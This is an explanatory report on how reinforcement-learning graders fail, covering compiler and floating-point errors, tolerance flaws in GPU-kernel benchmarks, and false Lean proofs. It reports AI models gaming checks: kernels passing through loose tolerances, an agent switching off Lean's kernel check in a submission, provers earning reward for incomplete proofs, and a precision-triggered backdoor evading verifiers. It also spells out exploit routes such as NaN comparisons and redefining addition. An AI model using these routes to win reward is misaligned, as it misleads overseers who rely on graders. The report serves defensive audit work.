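In the third report, *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, a user called cmlsharp (2025) added up the array 1, 2, 3 with an end position beyond the last element. The definition gave 6, but the compiled code gave 0. A developer proposed a fix within an hour, but the next day another user, working with Claude Code, found that the new version could crash. cmlsharp suggested proving that the fast versions match their definitions.

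Without such a proof, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The tests need to include extreme values. The 8-bit counter described earlier, for example, agrees with its model on every log with fewer than 256 passes, so tests that use only short logs would miss the error.

### Which remaining errors matter most to a grader

There is strong evidence that verification works where developers apply it. Csmith was designed to test the middle stages of compilers, where optimisation takes place. It found bugs in those stages in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's, which are verified.

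The remaining errors were concentrated at the boundary of what the proofs covered, and a submission can reach part of that boundary. The archive parser, the memory allocation code and the string function all handled data from outside the program. A verified grader usually has similar parts, and every rollout can give them new data. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally rely on a bug in Coq. But an agent in training may try strange inputs many times, so it helps little that the errors appear only in unusual cases.

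Compiler bugs are usually less exposed to the agent. Engineers compile the grader before training, and with proper isolation the agent cannot change the resulting binary. If the compiler has printed "and" instead of "nand", every rollout has the same error, and tests of the binary have a fair chance of finding it. An engineer with limited time should therefore probably verify the parser first, then check the runtime functions that the grader uses, and then replace the ordinary compiler with a verified one.

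That order changes if the grader compiles the submission. The agent then chooses the compiler's input and can look for programs that the compiler translates wrongly, much as Csmith does.

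## Checking the arithmetic

A correct compiler preserves the arithmetic that the source code specifies. For fractions, this is usually floating-point arithmetic, but most theorems about rewards are about real numbers. A true theorem can therefore fail to hold for the running reward, and an agent can sometimes exploit the difference.

### How machine numbers differ from real numbers

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The binary64 format keeps 53 significant binary digits, binary32 keeps 24, and bfloat16, which machine-learning programs use to save memory, keeps 8. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. If two are equally near, it normally picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

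Between 256 and 512, consecutive bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A bfloat16 counter that goes up by 1 at a time therefore never gets past 256. If a grader counted both the tests and the passes this way, a submission that passed 256 of 300 tests would earn full reward.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In binary32, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs in a batch. Some instructions also multiply and add with a single rounding instead of two. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a floating-point library for Lean, gives an example in a 24-bit format, where (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 is −2⁻¹⁸ with one rounding and 0 with two.

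A result too large for the format becomes infinity, as 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ does in binary32. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or dividing zero by zero, gives NaN ("not a number"), and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. For real numbers, "reject if the error exceeds the tolerance" and "accept if the error is at most the tolerance" are the same rule. When the error is NaN, a grader that uses the first rule accepts the submission and one that uses the second rejects it.

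NaN also spreads. The training method described earlier subtracts the average of the other seven rewards from each attempt's reward, so one NaN reward turns all eight differences into NaN.

### Breaking the shaping theorem

By the shaping theorem, a bonus of F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) per step adds up to −Φ(s₀) over an endless run, whatever the agent does. Small changes to the code make this false.

In the earlier loop between states with potentials 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, the correct bonuses of 0.9 for going up and −1 for going down cancel out. If a programmer leaves γ out of the bonus, they become 1 and −1. The trainer still discounts later steps, so the loop is worth

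1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.526.

Moving up once and staying there is worth even more, because the agent gets the bonus of 1 and never pays it back.

Suppose the formula is right but the trainer sets negative rewards to zero. Going up still earns 0.9 and going down is no longer penalized, so the loop is worth about 4.74, as calculated earlier. If completing the task ends the run with a true reward of 1, the agent earns more by repeating the loop forever than by completing the task.

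Rounding can do similar damage even when the formula is correct and nothing clips the rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Φ is the number of visible tests that pass. The program rounds only the product γΦ to bfloat16 and computes everything else exactly. The table is for an agent that stays in one state forever. Its bonus at each step is γΦ − Φ, and its total is that bonus divided by 1 − γ = 0.01.

| | Φ = 280 | Φ = 300 |
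|---|---|---|
| Exact γΦ | 277.2 | 297 |
| γΦ in bfloat16 | 278 | 296 |
| Exact bonus per step | −2.8 | −3 |
| Bonus per step after rounding | −2 | −4 |
| Total according to the theorem | −280 | −300 |
| Total after rounding | −200 | −400 |

The 297 is a tie between 296 and 298, and the rule for ties picks 296.

These errors can change which policy is best. An agent that starts with 280 passing tests and leaves the code alone gets −200. An agent that repairs the other 20 tests in a single step gets 296 − 280 = 16 for that step and −4 for every later one, which totals 16 − 0.99 × 400 = −380. The theorem gives −280 for both. The true reward for the repair would have to exceed 180 to make up the difference.

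### When rounding is harmless

Write e(s) for the rounding error in γΦ(s), which is +0.8 at Φ = 280 and −1 at Φ = 300. The total bonus is then

−Φ(s₀) + e(s₁) + γe(s₂) + γ²e(s₃) + …

The errors act as a second reward for visiting certain states, so they matter only if the agent can influence them.

Rounding Φ is harmless if the program does it once and uses the rounded value everywhere, because the rounded values are still a function of the state and the theorem holds for every such function. Rounding γ is also harmless if the trainer discounts with the same rounded value. The bfloat16 number nearest to 0.99 is 0.98828125. If the bonus used that number while the trainer used 0.99, staying at Φ = 280 would give a total discounted bonus of about −328, even with no other rounding.

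An error that adds the same amount to the score of every attempt at a task disappears when the trainer subtracts the other attempts' average score from each one. Whole-number scores have no rounding error up to 2²⁴ in binary32, but only up to 256 in bfloat16.

In other cases a bound on the error may be enough. At this size, bfloat16 rounding changes γΦ by at most 1, so it changes a policy's total by at most 100. In binary32 the product changes by at most about 0.000015 and the total by about 0.0015, so two policies can swap places only if their true totals differ by less than 0.003. Because an agent can mix policies, some pairs will always be that close. The rewards are therefore still hackable in the strict sense, but a swap lowers the true total by no more than 0.003.

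Rounding errors can be unsafe even though they often look random, because an agent that can choose the inputs can also choose the errors. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, notes that a fixed input produces fixed errors, and that the same error repeats on structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values.

### Attacks on verified neural networks

A grader may itself be a neural network, and researchers have proved that some neural image classifiers are robust. Such a proof guarantees that an image keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images that violate this guarantee in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

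They started with a network and a verifier, MIPVerify, which either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they had the verifier find the permitted image with the smallest margin between the correct label and the runner-up. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel to shift the accumulated rounding errors, and kept the changes that reduced the margin.

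Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the proof covered but the running network mislabelled. The worst implementation used a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors and failed in 32 of its 64 cases. Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary images fail.

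A second verifier, CROWN, uses looser bounds. It certified 29 of the original images from one dataset but none of the 32 dimmed ones. The margin left by the looser bounds was accidental, and Jia and Rinard defeated CROWN on all five implementations when they could also choose the network's weights.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied attackers who supply the network. An agent can do this when its task is to train a model that the grader will verify. The researchers added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64, and used its output to switch the network to wrong labels. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, and all ten missed this backdoor.

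The behavior of three other networks depended on the order in which numbers were added. One network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 on the same GPU and software. All ten configurations detected that network's backdoor, six missed a harder one, and all ten missed the hardest. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but not a failure in practice.

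The verifiers' bounds on the real-number network can be correct in all these cases. Szász and colleagues stress that running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the network in use would still round its results.

### Graders with tolerances

Because correct programs can round differently, graders of numerical code usually accept small errors. A common test, PyTorch's "allclose", accepts an output if

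|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|,

where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. If the correct values are smaller than a, an array of zeros passes.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found this flaw in KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast GPU programs, known as kernels. At bfloat16 precision, where both tolerances are 0.01, an output of all zeros passes on 4 of the 60 problems they examined. One of these problems asks for a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025, which is within 0.01 of zero.

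Two model-written kernels scored well despite producing wrong output. One treated each row as 384 separate pieces, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.741 times the reference's speed, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of the output and scored 283 times the reference's speed. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Nobody had trained the models against this grader, but doing so would reinforce such kernels for being fast.

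Their repair divides the error by the size of the correct output, so an array of zeros has an error of 100%. It also checks how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of the three checks catches both kernels. The flaw is easy to repeat. Even the first draft of their own benchmark had a problem whose largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

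A tolerance can also let lower-precision arithmetic go undetected. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a GPU benchmark from NVIDIA, describes agents that did 32-bit tasks in 16-bit arithmetic and converted the results back. The benchmark now uses tighter tolerances and allows lower precision only when the result still meets them.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, looked for errors that would count as errors at any numerical tolerance. They tested 2,638 machine-written kernels that another project had accepted and released as training examples, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed. In most of the failures, 868, the kernel returned ordinary numbers for inputs containing NaN or infinity where the reference did not. Some of these kernels may never have been meant to handle such inputs. Without that test, 229 kernels (8.7%) still failed,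 for reasons such as giving different results on repeated runs.

Tolerances can be too strict as well. Shi found that PyTorch's default settings rejected 24% of correct runs of one kernel library. In one case the kernel returned 0.00146484 and the accurate answer was about 0.00146491, but the low-precision reference gave 0.0018158. A grader that relies on such a reference gives zero to correct work because the reference is wrong. But looser settings have hidden real bugs. One library's test, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5, missed a memory error that corrupted the output.

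#### Mathematical constructions

Similar problems arise when a grader scores a mathematical object. AlphaEvolve is a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps high-scoring ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it exploited "leaky" verifiers. Some verifiers were leaky because they used a discrete approximation of a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

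One circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares three graders for it, which allow constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁷ and none. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, increasing every radius in a valid packing by half the tolerance adds 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013 to the score. This is much less than the 0.00012 by which one recent record beat the previous one, but it could decide a closer contest. Shrinking the circles slightly makes the packing valid again.

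*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) describes a grader that tests a proposed formula at random parameter values. By a theorem, a wrong formula fails with probability 1 in exact arithmetic, but this no longer holds when the grader uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In one example, the discrepancy halves each time a size parameter r increases by one, and it drops below the tolerance at r = 19.

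### Remedies and their costs

#### Exact numbers

Many rewards need no fractions. With γ = 99/100 and whole-number potentials, a program can store the shaping bonus in hundredths as 99Φ(s′) − 100Φ(s), which is always an integer. *GigaEvo* (2025) also uses only integers to check arrangements of touching spheres. The centres have integer coordinates, and the grader compares squared distances using integers of unlimited size, so it never rounds a square root.

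Exact arithmetic takes much more computation when numbers pass through many operations. If the trainer also added up the discounted bonuses exactly, the denominator would gain two decimal digits per step and reach about 2,000 digits after 1,000 steps. One way to limit the computation is to search in floating point and check only the final answer exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this by rounding the solution to rational numbers and recalculating everything from them. Logarithms are usually irrational, so the check replaces each one with a rational bound on the side that keeps the conclusion valid.

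Jia and Rinard point out that an exact verifier for neural networks is useful only if the network also runs exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. They suggest restricting networks to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that rounding to the nearest permitted value can remove the numerical error completely.

Exact arithmetic also relies on software that must be trusted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records that Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a library for large integers, because bugs in earlier versions could in rare cases cause Lean to produce unsound results.

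#### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The grader gives the reward only if the whole interval meets the requirement. Because intervals grow, the grader may reject correct work near the threshold. For example, if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, even though it is always 0.

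The bounds also depend on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds calculated in one order can fail to contain the result the computer gets by adding in another order. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

Shi's tool calculates a separate error bound for each output value from the inputs and the precision of each step. It caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It rejected none of the 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. Its normal mode assumes that rounding errors average out to zero, which makes the bound grow more slowly. A grader under attack should use the worst-case mode, which does not need that assumption.

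#### A fixed order of evaluation

If the order of operations, precision and rounding rule are fixed and known, interval bounds computed in the same order cover the result. Fixing the order also gives identical submissions identical scores. But it limits how freely a GPU can divide up the work, and *TAO* (2025) describes the performance loss and engineering effort of existing systems that do this as "non-trivial". *TAO* instead accepts any result within an error range set for each type of operation.

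#### Proofs about floating-point numbers

An engineer can also prove the theorem for the arithmetic that the program uses. Until August 2026, Lean's floating-point type had no definition that a proof could use. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes the logical model that was added then. With it, an engineer can prove, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. Lean's developers compared the model with the compiled operations on standard test cases but did not prove that the two agree.

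A specification can also use the wrong kind of equality. In Lean, a program that compares NaN with itself gets "false", but a proof can establish that NaN equals itself, because the program's comparison and mathematical equality are different relations. The grader runs the program's comparison, so a theorem stated with mathematical equality does not describe its test.

FloatLib adds theorems about rounding, including one that bounds the error at half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. An engineer could use this to prove the 0.0015 bound above. Many of the theorems require the result to be finite, so the engineer would also have to rule out overflow. FloatLib's verified software takes 138.6 nanoseconds for a binary32 addition, compared with 22.9 for SoftFloat, a widely used unverified library. The difference hardly matters for a few additions per rollout but would matter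 for a large neural network. The proofs do not cover the processor's own floating-point instructions.

Sometimes it is enough to prove that rounding never changes a decision. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that, with a suitable precision and tolerance for each problem, the floating-point version of a method for solving optimisation problems makes the same choices as the exact version.

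#### Rejecting NaN and infinity

A grader can check that every number is finite before it compares anything, and give zero if any is not. This adds almost no computation and removes the difference between the two acceptance rules. The check has to come before any clipping, since clipping can turn an infinity into an ordinary high score.

Some tasks have correct answers that contain NaN or infinity, so a verifier that banned these values would reject correct solutions. Shah and Shrestha's verifier instead requires them to appear in the same positions as in the reference, with the same signs for infinities, and compares only the remaining numbers within a tolerance. The final reward, however, should always be finite, so the trainer can reject any reward that is NaN or infinite.

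## Finding the code and settings the proof leaves out

Compilers and rounding can change the behaviour of code that a proof covers. Graders also contain code and settings that the proof doesn't cover, and users add more over time.

### Why a proof covers only a fragment

Part of the reason is Rice's theorem, a classical result about program analysis. If a property concerns what programs do when they run, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

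Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies results of this kind to a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it may run. Every approval needs a certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. One rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can approve every program that obeys this rule and none that breaks it:

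1. Take any program M, and build a second program that runs M and opens the safe if M ever stops. The second program obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever.
2. Suppose a certificate existed for every obedient program and for no other. Someone could then run M while searching for a certificate for the second program.
3. Either M would stop or a certificate would turn up, so this method would always reveal whether M stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every M.

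Violations are easier to confirm, because the certificate can be the number of steps after which the safe opens. But if the rule is that published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no rulebook is enough to confirm all the violations either.

The theorem is about a single set of rules for all programs, so an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular grader is correct. It also assumes unlimited time and memory. With a time limit, a checker can run each program until the limit, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend essentially the whole limit on some programs. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that typical programs rarely cause this problem and adversarial ones do. That rarity offers little protection for a grader, because training searches for submissions that the grader misjudges.

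Engineers therefore prove theorems about a fragment, a restricted set of programs or inputs. For a single grader, the main obstacle is usually effort, because every feature in the model makes the proof longer. The formal core of the small grader described earlier, for example, handles only a list of zeros and ones. A proof checker limits the problem by requiring the submitter to supply the proof, so its kernel only has to check each step. Users then want to read other log formats or write scripts that search for proofs, but the original theorem doesn't cover these additions.

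### Bugs in connecting code

Verified code needs other code to connect it to files and networks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the connecting code, three in the verification tools, two in the specifications and none in the verified protocols.

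Several of these bugs could easily occur in a grader:

- **Mixing data with commands.** One server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but a client could also put these characters inside an argument. The server then read one request as several. A grader that reads test results line by line has the same weakness if the submission can print to the log.
- **Treating an error as an absence.** While recovering from a crash, a server assumed that its saved data did not exist whenever it failed to open the file. A temporary error, such as too many open files, made it answer as if earlier operations had never happened. A grader could make the same mistake with a file of failed tests.
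- **Running out of memory.** A function generated from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not modelled the memory the function used.

A signal from the operating system could cause one system's verifier to accept an incorrect program. One specification bug was a missing requirement that the server carry out a repeated request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the program still verified.

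The parts with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, which makes them practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote small programs that call the connecting code without going through the verified code. They also wrote a tool that duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false system errors. Together with tests of the specifications and verifiers, these detect 13 of the 16 bugs, though the researchers already knew about all 16. The study did not look for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the core of the verifiers, so it cannot show that those parts are safer.

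### Proofs that never reached the kernel

A Lean file is a program as well as a proof. Commands called tactics search for proof steps, and a file can define new tactics, notation and commands. Lean runs this code to produce a complete proof, which the kernel then checks. If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean stores the theorem in its environment, the record of everything accepted so far. A grader that only compiles the file and looks for error messages therefore relies on much more than the kernel.

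*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the smaller model solved 13 problems that the much larger one had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62 of 658. The report presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs as examples, but both were incomplete.

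Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause on Lean's discussion forum. A tactic had left a gap in the proof and filled it with a kind of placeholder that Lean uses only for gaps it has already reported, but Lean had not reported this one. When the same proof caused a second error, Lean suppressed the error message because the message contained the placeholder. The second error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem, so the theorem never reached the kernel or the environment. The file compiled without any errors or warnings.

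The false assumption was that a file that compiles without errors contains a proof of its theorem. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a user interface bug because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison added that people who build graders should check that the theorem is in the environment. By version 4.13, Lean stored the theorem and warned about the gap. Zhu then found a variant of the bug in what was then the current version, and the developers fixed it for version 4.20.

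Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, including one for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. Rute found that one standard check, lean4checker, would have missed the false proofs because it sends stored theorems through the kernel again, and no theorem had been stored. Another standard check, asking Lean for the theorem's axioms (the statements it assumes without proof), would have exposed them by producing an error, since no theorem of that name existed.

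### An audit of stored axioms

When Lean stores an incomplete theorem, it lists the gap among the theorem's axioms as sorryAx. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked this list for every proof that compiled in their experiments. They tested three models, including the smaller DeepSeek model, on four benchmarks. In plain sampling, a model writes many separate proofs. Tree search also has the model propose intermediate goals, and uses the share of proofs that compile to help decide which ones to pursue. The table shows the DeepSeek model's results on 659 PutnamBench problems.

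| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Raising the number of plain attempts from 32 to 128 appears to solve five more problems before the audit, but only one more after it. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger number of false proofs to tree search. At 128 attempts, the audit removed about the same share from each method, 44% from plain sampling and 43% from tree search.

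The grading server had scanned these proofs for the usual sign of a gap and found none. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15. When Morrison tested the original flaw on that version, Lean did print a warning, so part of the fault may lie in how the server reads Lean's messages.

The audit found no such proofs from the other two models, or from the DeepSeek model on the other three benchmarks. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, also found no gaps in 635 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina. Rute had reported a false miniF2F proof the year before, so DeepSeek may have corrected its published files by then.

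### Settings and symbols inside the submission

In the theorem-proving run mentioned earlier, which came from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent turned on a debug option that makes Lean skip the kernel's check, then submitted something that did not prove the theorem. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch, but the option was in the submitted source, so the rebuild skipped the check too.

The agent had also tried to alter the build cache, which holds previously compiled files, but abandoned the attempt. That change never entered the submitted patch, so it had no effect on the reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that rejecting patches that mention this one option would not fix the underlying problem. The grader's owner has to specify which parts of a submission may influence the check.

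Even when the kernel runs and the proof is complete, the theorem may not mean what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a file that redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication. In that file, "1 + 0 = 0" means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel is right to accept it. The proof also passes lean4checker and uses no suspicious axioms, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

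The grader's owner can fix this by writing the statement in a separate file and comparing its stored form with the submission's. The stored form identifies which addition the plus sign refers to. The comparison works less well when the agent must supply part of the statement, such as the answer to a competition problem. The theorem's meaning then depends on the agent's definition, so someone also has to check that the definition is a real answer.

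No single check catches all four failures:

| Check | Theorem never stored | Gap stored as an axiom | Kernel check switched off | Addition redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile and look for errors | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Send stored theorems through the kernel again | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| List the axioms | Catches | Catches | Can miss | Misses |
| Compare the stored statement with a reference | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches |

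### Other code that a submission can bring

The string function that Trail of Bits examined was one of Lean's own fast replacements, but a submission can introduce replacements too. It can attach faster code to a definition, such as a foreign function, usually written in C. If the task is to write a verified program, an agent could prove a theorem about one function while the grader's tests run another. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss points out that Lean's list of axioms does not record these replacements.

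A second route is to extend the language. Morrison notes that a file could redefine the "theorem" command to do nothing. Lean would then accept any statement without storing it.

Code can also run before the grader starts checking. Mario Carneiro, who is writing a verified version of Lean's kernel, examined SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a reference file. SafeVerify did not check the files that the submission imports. An agent that controls one of those files can fill it with unchecked theorems, or with code that Lean runs while loading the file. SafeVerify's developer had accepted this because the tool was meant for single-file submissions, which can import only from a fixed installation. That assumption would not hold for a grader that accepts whole projects.

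### An audit procedure

1. **List every input the submitter controls.** For a Lean grader, this includes the source files, imported files, build scripts, compiler options, caches and anything left running in the container. For each one, write down when the grader reads it and whether reading it can run code.

2. **Allow only named features.** A list of banned words is likely to miss something. Rute mentions developers who were surprised to learn that Lean has several ways to mark a gap, presumably because their models had found one in training. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper need not classify every program. It needs a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A Lean grader's list could include ordinary definitions and lemmas, standard tactics and one fixed library, while excluding new commands, foreign functions and changes to options. Honest proofs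 that use anything else will earn nothing, so the owner should test the list on correct proofs from several sources.

3. **Rebuild with trusted settings.** Run the submission's code in one container and copy only the stored proofs to another. There, a separate program with the grader's own copy of Lean, library and options should send them through the kernel again. Voss recommends a separate machine for the most demanding cases, because a Lean file can run any code and could alter the Lean installation that checks it. Cached library files save time and are safe if the agent had no way to change them.

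4. **Check what Lean has stored.** Confirm that the theorem exists, that its statement matches the reference, and that it depends only on permitted axioms. Most Lean mathematics needs just three standard ones. The submission's code could alter the command that lists axioms, and a bug in one version of Lean made that command skip some entries, so the grader should run its own copy after step 3.

The owner must also decide whether to allow proofs that rely on compiled code, which require trusting Lean's compiler as well. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), by SafeVerify's developer, reports 11 such proofs among Kimina's miniF2F solutions. The one described in detail was harmless and only counted the members of a small set.

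5. **Reprove or retest after every change.** When someone adds a feature, extend the model and the proof to cover it. If that is impractical, run the grader on past exploits, honest proofs and deliberately false statements, and record the feature as an assumption. An upgrade of Lean or its library counts as a change. Vamshi and Yang cite a case in which the same prover's score on miniF2F fell from 90% to 80% under a newer version of the library.

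GasStationManager also suggests adding false theorems to the training set, so that a reward for one reveals a flaw in the checker. Rute doubts that a model would attempt an obviously false statement, so these theorems should look plausible. Discarding every model that gets caught may favour models that exploit the checker only on other theorems.

Rechecking an entire library for every rollout is too slow for training. Rute proposes a fast check during training and a stricter one at intervals. If 1% of accepted proofs rely on an exploit, strictly checking a random sample of 300 accepted proofs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The trainer will already have rewarded any exploits used since the last strict check, so developers should keep earlier versions of the model to return to.

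Language models can help choose which proofs to check first. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both found the gap, but they also rejected a valid proof that used tactics they could not follow. A model's objection is therefore a good reason to run the strict check, but not to cancel the reward.

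## Testing the proof checker

The audit procedure above relies on Lean's kernel to check whether a stored proof is valid. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that let the kernel accept proofs of false statements. AI models had helped find at least five of them.

### How a small kernel works

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, any program, even a badly written one, may search for a proof. It must then give the kernel, a relatively small checker, a proof term that spells out the whole argument in a small formal language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, describes this as the de Bruijn criterion, which means readers need to trust only the kernel and can ignore errors in the search.

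In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. If f proves that A implies B, and a proves A, then the term "f a" proves B. To check this term, the kernel works out that f takes a proof of A, works out what a proves, and compares the two. If a proves another statement C, the kernel must reject the term, unless A and C become the same after calculation, as 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 4 do. Most of the kernel's work is finding the types of expressions and deciding whether two expressions are equal.

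The kernel must also process the data types that users define. For each one, it generates a recursor, which is the rule for induction over that type. The recursor for whole numbers lets a proof conclude that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and passes from each n to n + 1. A recursor has a type, which specifies the arguments it takes, and computation rules, which specify how it runs, and the two must agree. Several of the 2026 bugs were in this part of the kernel.

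### What follows from a soundness bug

A contradiction implies every statement, so one soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. How much this matters depends on who supplies the proof.

A bug in the proof checker affects an engineer's theorem about a grader only if the proof relies on that bug, which is unlikely to happen by accident. According to the Lean Language Reference, the three bugs that OpenAI reported in August all need a deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code. The engineer can rerun the old proof through the repaired kernel, and if it passes, the theorem stands. An AI system that is rewarded for completing the proof deserves less trust, because it could earn the reward by constructing such an input.

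If the reward is a proof check, the kernel is part of the grader and the agent chooses the kernel's input. An agent that finds a way to prove one contradiction can earn full reward on every task, including tasks whose statements are false. By contrast, most of the exploits described earlier depended on a flaw in a particular task, such as a leftover copy of the answer. The grader's owner should keep every accepted proof and recheck them all after each kernel fix, to find out whether training has reinforced an exploit.

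### The bugs found in 2026

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven ways to prove a false statement in the proof assistant Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had soundness bugs too.

Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found the first bug in Lean's series, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where easier ways to cheat already existed.

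The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which both the official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda had accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug as #14576.

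In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The bug concerned nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type that it generates. If none of the type's fields used a certain argument, that argument disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it, so a submission could put an invalid expression there. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day.

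According to Openwall (2026), a security site, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening." In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that the fixes were first released on August 21. Version 4.34.0, released in September, also included them.

**Caching (#14806).** To save time, the kernel cached expressions it had found equal in groups, so if x equalled y and y equalled z, all three went into one group. The kernel's equality test never wrongly returns yes, but it sometimes returns no for equal expressions. It could return no when it compared x and z directly, but yes if it had already made the other two comparisons and put x and z in the same group. Either result was harmless alone, but the kernel made the same comparison at two stages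 of building a recursor and relied on the results matching. For one specially constructed data type they differed, so the recursor's type and computation rule were inconsistent. The kernel now caches only the exact pairs it has compared.

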